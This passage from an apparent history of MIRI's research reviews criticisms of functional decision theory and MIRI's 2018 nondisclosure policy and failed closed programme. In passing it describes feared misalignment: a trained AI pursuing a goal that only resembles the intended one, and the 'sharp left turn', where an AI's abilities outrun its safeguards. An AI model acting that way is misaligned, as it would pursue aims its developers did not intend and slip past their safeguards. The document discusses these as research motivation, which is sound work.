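Schwarz's simplest example is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never face such a choice again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim has already received one. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

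In 2022 a commenter objected that FDT would recommend paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes threatened people regardless of whether they were likely to pay. Suppose the demand is $1 and ruin costs $100,000. Let p be the chance that a person who would pay receives a threat, and r the chance for a person who would refuse. Refusing is the better policy only if $100,000 × r is less than $1 × p, so payers must be over 100,000 times as likely as refusers to receive threats. Schwarz agreed that the blackmailer's reliability matters, but if the blackmailer is reliable enough, FDT still recommends refusing, which is the recommendation he objects to.

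He also disputed that FDT agents do better. Among people who have already received the threat, causal agents lose $1 and FDT agents lose everything. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the threats they never receive. A designer who cared about those could instead build a causal agent too proud to give in to blackmail. The commenter replied that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy, and abandons any standard for judging decision theories. That is a reasonable concern for an AI designer, who may not want to alter the AI's goals for tactical reasons, but it does not show that refusing is rational for a person who lacks such pride.

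In another of Schwarz's cases, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but would rather exist miserably than not at all. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, they might never have been born, so it recommends having children. Readers objected that the father's situation must have differed, because his own existence did not depend on such a choice unless his father had faced it too, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the example requires only some reason to believe that the choices were alike. He asked readers to apply the theory properly instead of making "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". Doing so requires knowing when two decisions depend on the same function, which the 2017 paper leaves open.

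Schwarz's report strongly criticised this gap. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies both that the large box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent could avoid this by not drawing every consequence, but then its probabilities would break the usual rules. That would undermine the authors' claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from conditions on preference and belief. Demski gave the best reply in a later discussion. He pointed out that logical induction gives useful probabilities to a reasoner that does not know everything its beliefs imply. However, he added that it had so far yielded only something close to evidential reasoning, so the objection still stands.

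### New cases from the comments

The comments under Schwarz's post also produced new problems. One reader, signing as D, wanted a version of the transparent boxes problem without the tempting million, and Schwarz helped make it precise. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she had worked out on Monday what FDT would recommend, and that she would have paid only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. Under FDT, returning the $9 is worth $11 and keeping it is worth $10, so Fred should return the $9, even though he already has the full $20.

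In 2022 the same pseudonymous reader commented again on the post, by then four years old, and described a problem for causal decision theory. Three identical autopilots control an aircraft by majority vote. A single autopilot can change the outcome only if the other two disagree, which means that something has gone wrong and the aircraft should divert. Schwarz, who generally defends causal decision theory, restated the case with three human pilots. Sensible pilots would vote to continue, but the theory seems to imply that each should vote to divert, because that is the better vote in the only situation where it matters. Schwarz found this perplexing and later wrote a separate post about it, *The three pilots problem for CDT*.

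### MacAskill's bomb

On 13 September 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong, hoping to clarify why the forum took the theory seriously and academic decision theorists did not. Demski had commented on a draft.

In MacAskill's main case, an agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so the choice will not affect any later dealings with others.

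| | Cost judged before the prediction | Cost judged after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death | Certain death |
| Take Right | $100, almost certainly | $100 |

FDT recommends Left. If the agent values its life at $10 trillion, a policy of taking Left costs 10¹³ × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, or a hundred-billionth of a dollar. FDT would favour Left for any life worth less than about $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

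Demski compared the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at excellent odds. The predictor's error rate is stated in the problem, so he thought it fair to judge the policy by that rate. Someone who worked at MIRI likewise compared the objection to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the passengers cannot get off once they learn the plane is going to crash, whereas the agent can still take Right.

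Several readers gave the stronger reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the rescued hitchhiker from paying the driver. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject or restrict the principle. Many people do think so, but a causal theorist can consistently deny it.

Other readers asked what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, then an agent who does see one must be real, the predictor must have made a mistake, and even updateless decision theory recommends Right. If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A purely selfish agent would still take Right, because a simulation ends whatever it chooses, but a real person who took Left would burn. One commenter accepted that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, but thought this mattered only for humans, since nobody has to build an AI with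 selfish values. That is a sensible defence of FDT as a guide to designing machines, but it weakens the 2017 paper's claim that FDT is a general theory of rational choice.

### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill also doubted that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. Suppose an ordinary calculator shows 4 for 2 + 2 and a foreign one shows −4. The foreign calculator may be computing the negative of the sum, or a minus sign may mark positive numbers in that country, in which case both calculators compute the same function. On his view, nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right. If so, nothing determines whether a predictor has run the agent's function, and FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation and two under another.

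A reader answered that the agent can use whichever translation suits the problem. If the simulation returns "une boite" where the agent would return "one box", the predictor treats the two answers alike, and so should the agent. This deals with differences of notation, but MacAskill had also raised a harder possibility. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function under a suitable interpretation, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence and called it one of the main obstacles. He noted that computational theories of consciousness also need facts about which computation is running. The problem is therefore not unique to FDT, but it remains unsolved.

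A predictor need not run anything like the agent's function. She might predict from nationality, knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, which MacAskill thought defeated much of its purpose. Most of those who replied accepted the recommendation, because taking one box would not change the agent's nationality. Demski partly agreed with MacAskill, because existing formal versions of FDT recommend two boxes more often than he would like, including in the "agent simulates predictor" problem.

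MacAskill's last complaint was that the paper never made clear in what sense FDT agents do better. He argued that causal decision theory can already recommend becoming a person who cooperates, while still judging each act of cooperation irrational. Demski proposed that the best policy is the one with the highest expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. MacAskill thought this absurd because someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both avocado and hummus and preferred hummus, would have to choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy, even by the original probabilities, is to choose whichever sandwich turns out to taste better. This reply answers the example and makes the claim more precise than it was in the paper.

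### A version that reached a journal

Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* had more success with academic reviewers, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it in May 2020. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, so the theory now had an advocate inside the discipline. He and Soares looked for cases in which they expected most readers to agree, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had defended FDT in cases that already divided philosophers.

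In one, Death predicts where the agent will be tomorrow and announces that he will be there too. The agent can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods. The numbers are the agent's payoffs:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
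| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Death has already chosen his destination, and whichever he chose, the agent does worse on Mount Olympus than in either city, so an agent following causal decision theory rules Olympus out. But Death always predicts correctly, so the agent will get 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus, and an FDT agent therefore climbs the mountain.

An evidential agent would climb too, so the paper uses another case to distinguish the theories. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites, which will cost $1,000,000, and the owner will not pay. An evidential agent pays, because owners who receive the letter and pay never have termites. An FDT agent refuses, because its choice affects only the circumstances in which the letter arrives. If the chance of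 termites is t, a policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − t) on average and prevents no infestation.

The manuscript of the paper is more careful than the 2017 preprint. It discusses particular versions of causal decision theory, including Joyce's, at length. It treats Newcomb's problem as too divisive to settle the argument, and acknowledges that FDT still lacks a full account of impossible suppositions and of when two algorithms are similar. It also states the central rule plainly: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The manuscript's abstract refers to "fatal counterexamples" to the older theories, which the published version softens to "counterexamples".

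The manuscript also omits the transparent boxes and every other case in which an FDT agent knowingly accepts a smaller payoff. The authors mention in a note that their preferred version of the theory differs in further ways. Publication therefore shows that a leading journal could be interested in FDT's treatment of predictors, but not that its reviewers accepted the part that Schwarz and MacAskill found hardest to believe. The authors acknowledged that the theory had grown out of "largely unpublished" dialogue among collaborators, which may help explain why outsiders found its commitments hard to identify.

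### What MIRI wanted from decision theory

A conversation between MIRI researchers and two Open Philanthropy staff members, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, made some of those commitments clearer. Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted it on LessWrong as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). The MIRI researchers' reasons for the work came from embedded agency. Garrabrant warned that an agent which naively pretends to be an ideal reasoner can cause a catastrophe. Demski wanted a theory of rationality that gives sound advice to agents with limited knowledge and computing power, and thought existing theories were very far from that. The subject is also more practical for programs than for humans because, as the MIRI employee in MacAskill's thread remarked, people will be able to put AI systems into situations like Newcomb's problem.

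Garrabrant separated three questions that the 2017 paper had conflated: whether agents should think of themselves as algorithms or as physical objects, whether they should compare options by conditional probabilities or by counterfactuals, and whether they should set aside what they have observed. He thought the paper was mainly about the first. Bensinger agreed, and said that in trying to bridge the gap to mainstream philosophers the paper had "brushed a lot of the interesting details under the rug" and had failed to make clear that FDT could use conditional probabilities. Dai disagreed with the paper's emphasis on causal graphs, and Soares recalled this as one reason Dai had declined to be a co-author.

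Beckstead asked how similar two agents must be for their choices to count as linked. In an election, for instance, how many extra votes does one person's decision bring? Demski suggested estimating how strongly the voters' decisions correlate, after forgetting some relevant information. He thought that so few people vote on the basis of such theories that each should mostly count only their own vote. Demski's method is a usable rule of thumb, but it leaves open how much information to forget.

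### The debate in 2026

In June 2026 the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog criticised FDT again in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). The post reports that nearly all philosophers sympathetic to the LessWrong community complain about its philosophical errors, especially in decision theory. One of its arguments is that FDT's followers would do badly under a government that tortured them for their views. A reply on LessWrong pointed out that anyone can invent such a punishment for any theory, and that FDT's proponents claim better results only in "fair" problems.

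Defining fairness is harder. Schwarz argued in 2018 that a causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot control. Demski responded in 2019 by considering only decisions that can be drawn as a single-player game tree, which cannot represent a punishment for holding a theory. The claim is precise in that setting, but it does not cover games with several players or agents that are uncertain about logic, the cases for which MIRI most wanted a theory.

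*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026), posted in July, describes the two sides as deadlocked and proposes a truce. Both sides agree that a person who can commit in advance to refusing blackmail should do so. The post recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who has made this commitment will pay the driver and even take the box with the bomb. Under the truce, critics can still call these acts irrational, as long as they agree that making the commitment was rational.

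Schwarz has found similar reasoning among his own students. Many of those who favour taking one box argue from the benefits of commitment, and they still take one box when both are transparent, although evidential theory recommends taking two. He too considers it uncontroversial that people should bind themselves before the prediction if they can. The remaining disagreement is about what someone who never made the commitment should do. In the discussion of MacAskill's bomb, one participant imagined such a person choosing Right because they had made no commitment, and was not sure how to reply.

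Philosophers have explored related ideas under other names. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is the closest, according to the 2026 post, because it requires agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act. Meacham published it in 2010, and Yudkowsky and Soares list him among their forerunners. A reader of MacAskill's critique thought Brian Hedden's 2023 counterfactual decision theory amounted to a version of FDT. According to the post, it does not, because Hedden's theory concerns which counterfactuals to use rather than whether to honour earlier commitments.

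### What the critics changed

The critics improved the explanation of FDT but changed little of its substance. Pressed by MacAskill, Demski stated what FDT is supposed to maximise and conceded that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining fair problems in a simple setting. Participants in the 2021 exchange then separated claims that the paper had combined. Levinstein and Soares stated the rule much as Schwarz had advised, though his report may not have influenced them. The central gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged in 2017, was still on Dai's list of open problems in 2023, so Schwarz's objection to impossible suppositions still stands.

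Tone may also have limited the exchange. Schwarz wrote in 2022 that the "hubris" of FDT's defenders was another reason for its poor reception among philosophers. On LessWrong, one commenter called MacAskill's critique "hilarious", and another asked them not to be mean. Still, most of the useful replies to both philosophers came from readers who had no part in writing the paper. They could reply to Schwarz because he had published a report that would normally have stayed with the journal.

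## MIRI's undisclosed research, 2017–2020

Schwarz and MacAskill could criticise functional decision theory in detail because MIRI had published it, but nobody outside the institute could do the same for its largest project of those years, which began in 2017. On 22 November 2018 Soares announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless the institute explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

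Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI's policy as the most extreme reaction so far to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences. Nesov had predicted in 2011 that secrecy would probably become appropriate one day, and MIRI's policy was the field's main trial of it.

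### What outsiders know about the work

The programme combined ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun an earlier version around 2015. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Developers choose how to measure the errors, but they do not design the reasoning that results. MIRI worried that a system trained this way might end up with a goal that only resembled the one its developers intended. For example, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented birth control to avoid having children.

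MIRI described the research only in general terms:

- Its researchers looked for new foundations for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but transparent and easier to aim at a chosen goal.
- They tried to work out which parts of thinking could be made transparent, without going back to older AI systems built from hand-written rules.
- They experimented with alignment problems that they considered deeper than any that researchers had yet put into software.

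MIRI hoped the work would help answer questions such as whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. It did not expect the new algorithms to match existing methods for speed or convenience, and Soares wrote that they would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Before a Haskell program runs, the compiler type-checks it and rejects it if, for example, it passes text to a function that takes a number. MIRI told prospective recruits that they would get clear feedback from questions like "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" Such checks catch faulty steps, but not faulty definitions or badly chosen problems. Soares acknowledged that MIRI had to rely mostly on abstract arguments to judge whether its concepts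 were becoming clearer, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

### Staff and spending

Earlier work in agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but MIRI believed that good engineers could contribute to the new programme. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. According to MIRI's review of 2018, three joined that year: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer. MIRI (2019) reported in its winter appeal for donations that it had added eight people by December 2019 and that a ninth was due to join, bringing the research team to 20.

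Spending grew faster than MIRI had forecast. The figures below come from its reviews and fundraising posts, including its update for 2020, published that December (MIRI 2020).

| Year | Forecast | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $2.8 million | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $4.4–5.5 million | About $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | Slightly above $7.4 million |

These amounts cover the whole institute, including its public research, recruitment and a new office, so they are an upper limit on what the closed programme cost. The 2020 figure also includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

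### The reasons for non-disclosure

Soares said he was explaining his thinking about the policy, not trying to prove that any rational person in his position would adopt it. His first reason was urgency. MIRI feared that AI with general human-level abilities would cause a catastrophe and might arrive before anyone understood how to make it safe. Explaining an idea to outsiders takes time that a researcher could spend on the next one, as MIRI's backlog of unwritten results in 2014 had shown. But a shortage of time is a reason to write fewer papers, and doesn't by itself require keeping rough notes and code private. Donald Hobson made this point in the LessWrong discussion of the policy, Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). He suggested posting rough scraps once MIRI was confident that they were safe, because dedicated readers would still work through them.

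Soares doubted that such scraps would help many people. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, and he kept meeting readers of MIRI's papers who had misunderstood the reasons for the research. He compared the current work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which other physicists could do without until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations. His argument is convincing about most AI researchers, but less so about the few people working on the same problems. Slepnev's tentative 2010 proof about cooperating programs, for example, was the starting point for a later MIRI workshop.

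A more serious reason for secrecy was that safety research might speed up AI in general. MIRI explained the risk with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method keeps rounding errors within known limits but makes no calculation faster, so its discoverers could safely share it with everyone. Nobody can recognise a cat in a photograph with probability theory alone, but researchers relied on it to develop the programs that can. If MIRI's eventual theory resembled interval arithmetic, MIRI should distribute it as widely as possible, but if it resembled probability theory, publishing it might help others build powerful AI before they could control it.

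MIRI thought it very hard to predict which kind of theory it would find, and nobody can take back a published idea. Both points support caution, but outsiders cannot judge how much caution was warranted, because only someone who has seen the ideas can estimate what others might do with them.

MIRI's two reasons for not publishing, the risk of helping others and the need for haste, are also in tension because they are strongest under opposite assumptions about how much time remains. MIRI acknowledged that if existing deep-learning methods were about to produce very capable AI, its own theories would have little time to influence anyone else's progress, so releasing them would matter less. But haste would matter most in that case. Soares's reply was consistent: he said in effect that MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time there was, and that he did not want a plan that was safe only if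 there was very little.

MIRI had direct evidence for only one of its claims, that working in public made its researchers avoid certain ideas. Several, including Soares, reported flinching from insights when they had not yet considered how others might misuse them. When MIRI held retreats or set aside rooms where discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. David Manheim recognised the difficulty from biosecurity, where experts avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats because bad actors might look into those threats. He agreed that keeping private thoughts apart from public ones "imposes a real cost".

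These reports deserve some weight, but MIRI gave no figures and did not compare closed retreats with open ones. In its update for 2020, MIRI wrote that small research retreats seemed to lead to unusually productive conversations, and presumed that much of the retreats' energy came from their novelty and fixed length. Privacy may therefore explain only part of what the researchers noticed. Even if it explains all of it, temporary privacy might have helped them just as much, as long as they could still veto publication later.

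Soares considered focus a minor reason for the policy. He said that early scientific work had often come from isolated people, and that startup founders found secrecy useful. Ben Pace, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, thought this argument made the policy "quite sensible" for an institute concerned only with research progress, but he thought it was a very bad strategy for attracting more people to the field.

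### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five drawbacks of not disclosing its research and expected them to be substantial. It would find recruitment harder, give less help to outside researchers, receive less feedback, have more trouble raising money and spend effort on keeping secrets. It planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about the loss to other researchers. It expected to feel the full effect of most of the other drawbacks.

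Recruitment went well by MIRI's own target. The institute could now judge fewer candidates by collaborating with them in public, so it relied on workshops, internships and job trials. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and spent about $170,000 on nine research internships. These methods can find able programmers but do less for people who are still some years from applying. Hobson pointed out that a student who hopes to join in five years prepares by reading the institute's current work.

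Outside researchers risked repeating MIRI's work. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights. He still understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial. Soares had conceded that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone was to find it independently and the less time others would have to build on it.

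MIRI was still able to raise money. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, almost 70 percent of the total, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. The number of new donors had fallen by 27 percent in 2018, but most of that year had passed before Soares announced the policy, so the policy can hardly have been the main cause.

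It is harder to assess how much feedback MIRI lost. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion argued that it had lost little, because outsiders had not checked its open work much either, and most academics and companies were not interested. The participant said that Christiano and Dai had engaged with the work, but mainly objected that they did not see why the approach would succeed, and could hardly become much more negative without proving that it would fail. The participant still regretted that such people could no longer engage with the research, and wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the following years. Someone else cited Open Philanthropy's review of logical induction as an example of outsiders evaluating the work.

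It is largely true that few people checked MIRI's work, but those who did made a difference. A forum reader noticed that the main theorem on probabilistic reflection was almost vacuous as stated, and a referee in 2016 found the gaps in Lemma 7. Outsiders could also influence the choice of problem, as Christiano did when he questioned Fallenstein's work on self-trust. Nobody outside MIRI could challenge the new programme in that way, because they did not know its assumptions.

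The discussion of the announcement gives a small example of what readers could contribute. John Maxwell thought that MIRI was confusing itself by using the word "optimization" in two senses. In mathematics, it means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used it for an agent that changes its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted that the two activities had much in common. The concept was central to the closed programme, and he could criticise MIRI's use of it only because Soares had used the word in public. He also argued for having several independent research teams, since they were unlikely to all miss the same fatal flaw. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, tried to imagine an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent, but had nothing from MIRI to check his guesses against.

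The policy also removed a public check on the institute's progress. At the start of 2018, Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas. He later judged that the published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. MIRI warned that this comparison was not a good guide to its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than he had expected. It then declined to make public predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

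### Secrecy between colleagues

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and co-authored several of its papers, described how secrecy affected the staff. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops with MIRI.) By her account, many researchers were working on secret projects before she left, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their own work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

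If this account is right, MIRI was restricting internal communication well over a year before it announced a policy towards outsiders. The executive also had to recognise which projects were related, something researchers usually do themselves by talking to each other.

The account led to a long argument about whether such rules made sense. One commenter thought that researchers who understood the dangers of AI should be as productive as possible, and therefore free to talk to one another. Others replied that governments and military contractors routinely limit information to people who need it, that any organisation with secrets will eventually have a leak, and that an employee who knows less can reveal less. Someone suggested that an institute has to set its rules in advance, because it may be too late by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret.

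Taylor objected that the rule against asking protected almost nothing. It concealed only who was working on a secret project, and knowing that would hardly help an outsider learn anything about AI. MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project without saying which one. This is a strong objection to that particular rule, and the comparison with military secrecy does not answer it. Another participant had the impression that many researchers preferred to say nothing because it was easier than keeping track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

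Soares wrote that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations. His examples did not concern the rule about asking colleagues. In an earlier comment, he had said that the disclosure policy helped researchers, and that they could make a project public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. His 2018 announcement had described a stricter arrangement for closed retreats and rooms, whose ideas could be shared outside only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", if at all.

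*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a published conversation between a former MIRI researcher and two LessWrong interviewers, mentions complaints from past employees about how MIRI divided up its projects. One interviewer imagined how hard it must be to build a component without knowing what it is for. These complaints are second-hand, but they would explain part of the overhead that MIRI had expected, because a programmer who does not know a component's purpose cannot judge which of its features matter.

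### The tiling paper that did not appear

While working mainly on the new programme, Soares found what he described as a solution to the original version of the tiling-agents problem. He mentioned it in the 2018 announcement as an example of unexpected connections between MIRI's projects. In a note, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he was not spending much time writing papers.

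In May 2019 MIRI still called the paper forthcoming, and it warned readers not to confuse Soares's result with one by Sam Eisenstat, who had published a solution to a version of the problem for agents that use logical induction. MIRI's publications list has no tiling paper by Soares from 2019 to 2021, and there is no sign that he published the result elsewhere.

Other researchers still treat tiling as an open problem. In his 2024 call for volunteers, *seeking collaborators*, Demski asked for ten hours a week over about three and a half months and noted that he had no funding for the work. James Payor, a researcher MIRI had hired in 2018, posted *Working through a small tiling result* on LessWrong in May 2025. He started from a simple version of the problem that Slepnev had posed, acknowledged that another user had made a similar point 13 years earlier, and asked readers for discussion and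 references.

The missing paper matters because "the original version" of the problem could mean several things. Löb's theorem rules out the direct solution for agents that act on proofs, so Soares must have changed an assumption, and the value of his result depends on which one. Readers cannot tell whether he avoided the weakness of Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, accepted a different weakness or made a mistake. He had planned to publish, so he presumably did not think the result dangerous. He said it stayed private because he gave writing a low priority. A page of definitions and a rough proof would have let others look for the changed assumption.

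### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new programme "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. A year into the policy, Soares again reported steady progress that was slower than expected. As evidence, he said he felt less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues would realise that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and similar relations, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed by how long this preparatory work had taken, but expected exciting results reasonably soon.

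Feeling less confused can be a sign of progress, and MIRI had always said that clearer concepts were its main product. But only the researchers themselves can tell whether they feel less confused, and they may also feel that way after settling on a neat but mistaken framework. Outside readers can test the new concepts by trying to use them, as readers of Dai's first post on updateless decision theory did.

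In December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not say whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. One reason for stopping was that he thought the work was moving too slowly to finish before very capable AI arrived. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to different experiments. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

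Secrecy might have contributed to any of the three causes he named. An outside programmer might have noticed a poor design, and an outside theorist might have recognised a known obstacle or a doubtful assumption. But the programme could also have failed in the same way if MIRI had published all its code. Its researchers were trying to replace the method behind most modern AI with a team of at most 20 people, some of whom were working on other things. Very few projects of that kind succeed, whether secret or public. No similar team tried the same ideas in public, so there is nothing to compare the outcome with.

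The main benefit that MIRI hoped for is just as hard to confirm. Keeping the ideas private prevented harm only if they could have helped others build dangerous AI. To judge whether they could have, or to find out what went wrong, outsiders would need to see the abandoned designs, or at least an account of why each one failed. MIRI did not provide such an account with its announcement, and most of its other research was also undisclosed. The data Clark hoped for therefore consist mostly of facts about hiring, money and the researchers' own impressions.

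One of those impressions concerns feedback during the pandemic, when many of the staff lived and worked together in quieter places outside Berkeley. MIRI reported that this led to shorter feedback cycles, experiments that were better at settling important questions, and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was abandoning the 2017 programme. Better communication may have helped the researchers recognise sooner that the programme was not working. But the improvement came from closer contact with colleagues, so it supports criticism of barriers within the institute more than criticism of barriers between the institute and outsiders.

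### A later project with similar restrictions

Thomas Kwa's account concerns a different team, which began work at MIRI in September 2022. He, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett wanted to understand the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its safeguards failed to keep up. Three others joined later, and the team gradually turned to more general questions about how ideal goal-directed systems think. Soares advised them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They usually worked on a problem for a few days to a few months, then dropped it because they decided it was intractable or not what they wanted.

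Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas, because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. Team members could share their own ideas but needed his approval to share his. Kwa explained to Bird Concept and colleagues that this distinction was hard to apply because the project's aim was to learn Soares's way of thinking. If someone used one of his general ideas to reach a new conclusion, they had to discuss how much of it came from him before sharing it. Kwa thought this discouraged the team from sharing anything.

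Soares later described the agreement differently. He said he had made it with Hebbar, and that the others owed their obligations to Hebbar and his judgement. He said he had tried to explain this to the whole team, perhaps without success. Kwa then clarified that Soares had demanded secrecy only in a couple of cases, and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. The misunderstanding was a drawback of the arrangement, because researchers who are unsure what they may share tend to share less than the rules allow.

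Near the end of the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited engineers for MIRI in 2018. He pointed out so many problems with their research and its purpose that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Shlegeris mainly argued that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect many easy discoveries. This is the clearest case in MIRI's later history of a researcher who believed that secrecy had delayed useful criticism, in this case of the team's choice of problem.

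Other members of the team disagreed with parts of Kwa's account. Jeremy Gillen found the restrictions basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He thought poor communication with Soares had made the work take about twice as long. Barnett, whose view was somewhere between theirs, thought the team had often lost months on ideas that Soares did not consider promising. Hebbar was still excited about a line of research he had started in June 2023. Besides secrecy, Kwa himself blamed inexperience, since nobody on the team had done research for long, and an unclear idea of how the work would reduce risk.

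Kwa explained in the comments why the team had been so cautious. He put the chance that Soares's way of thinking would help people build more powerful AI at roughly 15 percent. If it would help, he gave it a 15 percent chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and a 50 percent chance if they talked to many people without publishing, for an overall risk of about 2 to 8 percent. During the project he would have put the chance that it would help at 45 percent, tripling the overall risk. If the team also had only a small chance of a breakthrough, sharing its ideas could do more harm than good on average. Soares added that he thought some of his ideas could possibly speed up AI, but he was far from confident in any particular one, since most ideas do not work.

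In hindsight, Kwa thought the team should have worked openly until it began to get impressive results, and only then become private. A reader objected that the earlier publications would already have given away information. Kwa replied that machine-learning researchers do not pursue everything they could in theory deduce from published work, so withholding the first impressive paper would still give considerable protection. Under his proposal, the team could have heard from critics like Shlegeris in its first months, when it had little to keep secret.

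## Embedded agency and the research that stayed public

In 2018, the year MIRI announced its non-disclosure policy, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, an account of the problems their team was still discussing openly. It appeared as a hand-drawn sequence and as a longer text, and a lightly rewritten academic version followed in February 2019. The open research that grew out of *Embedded Agency* outlasted both the closed programme and the MIRI team behind it.

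### Four problems for an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to influence. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, describes an agent like Alexei, but no comparable theory describes one like Emmy. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, but no program can compute AIXI, so none of those environments contains it.

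*Embedded Agency* divides her difficulties into four overlapping groups:

- **Decision theory.** Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to scores and choose the input with the highest score. Emmy's choice is just another fact about her world. She will make only one choice, so it is unclear what it means for a different one to have been worse.
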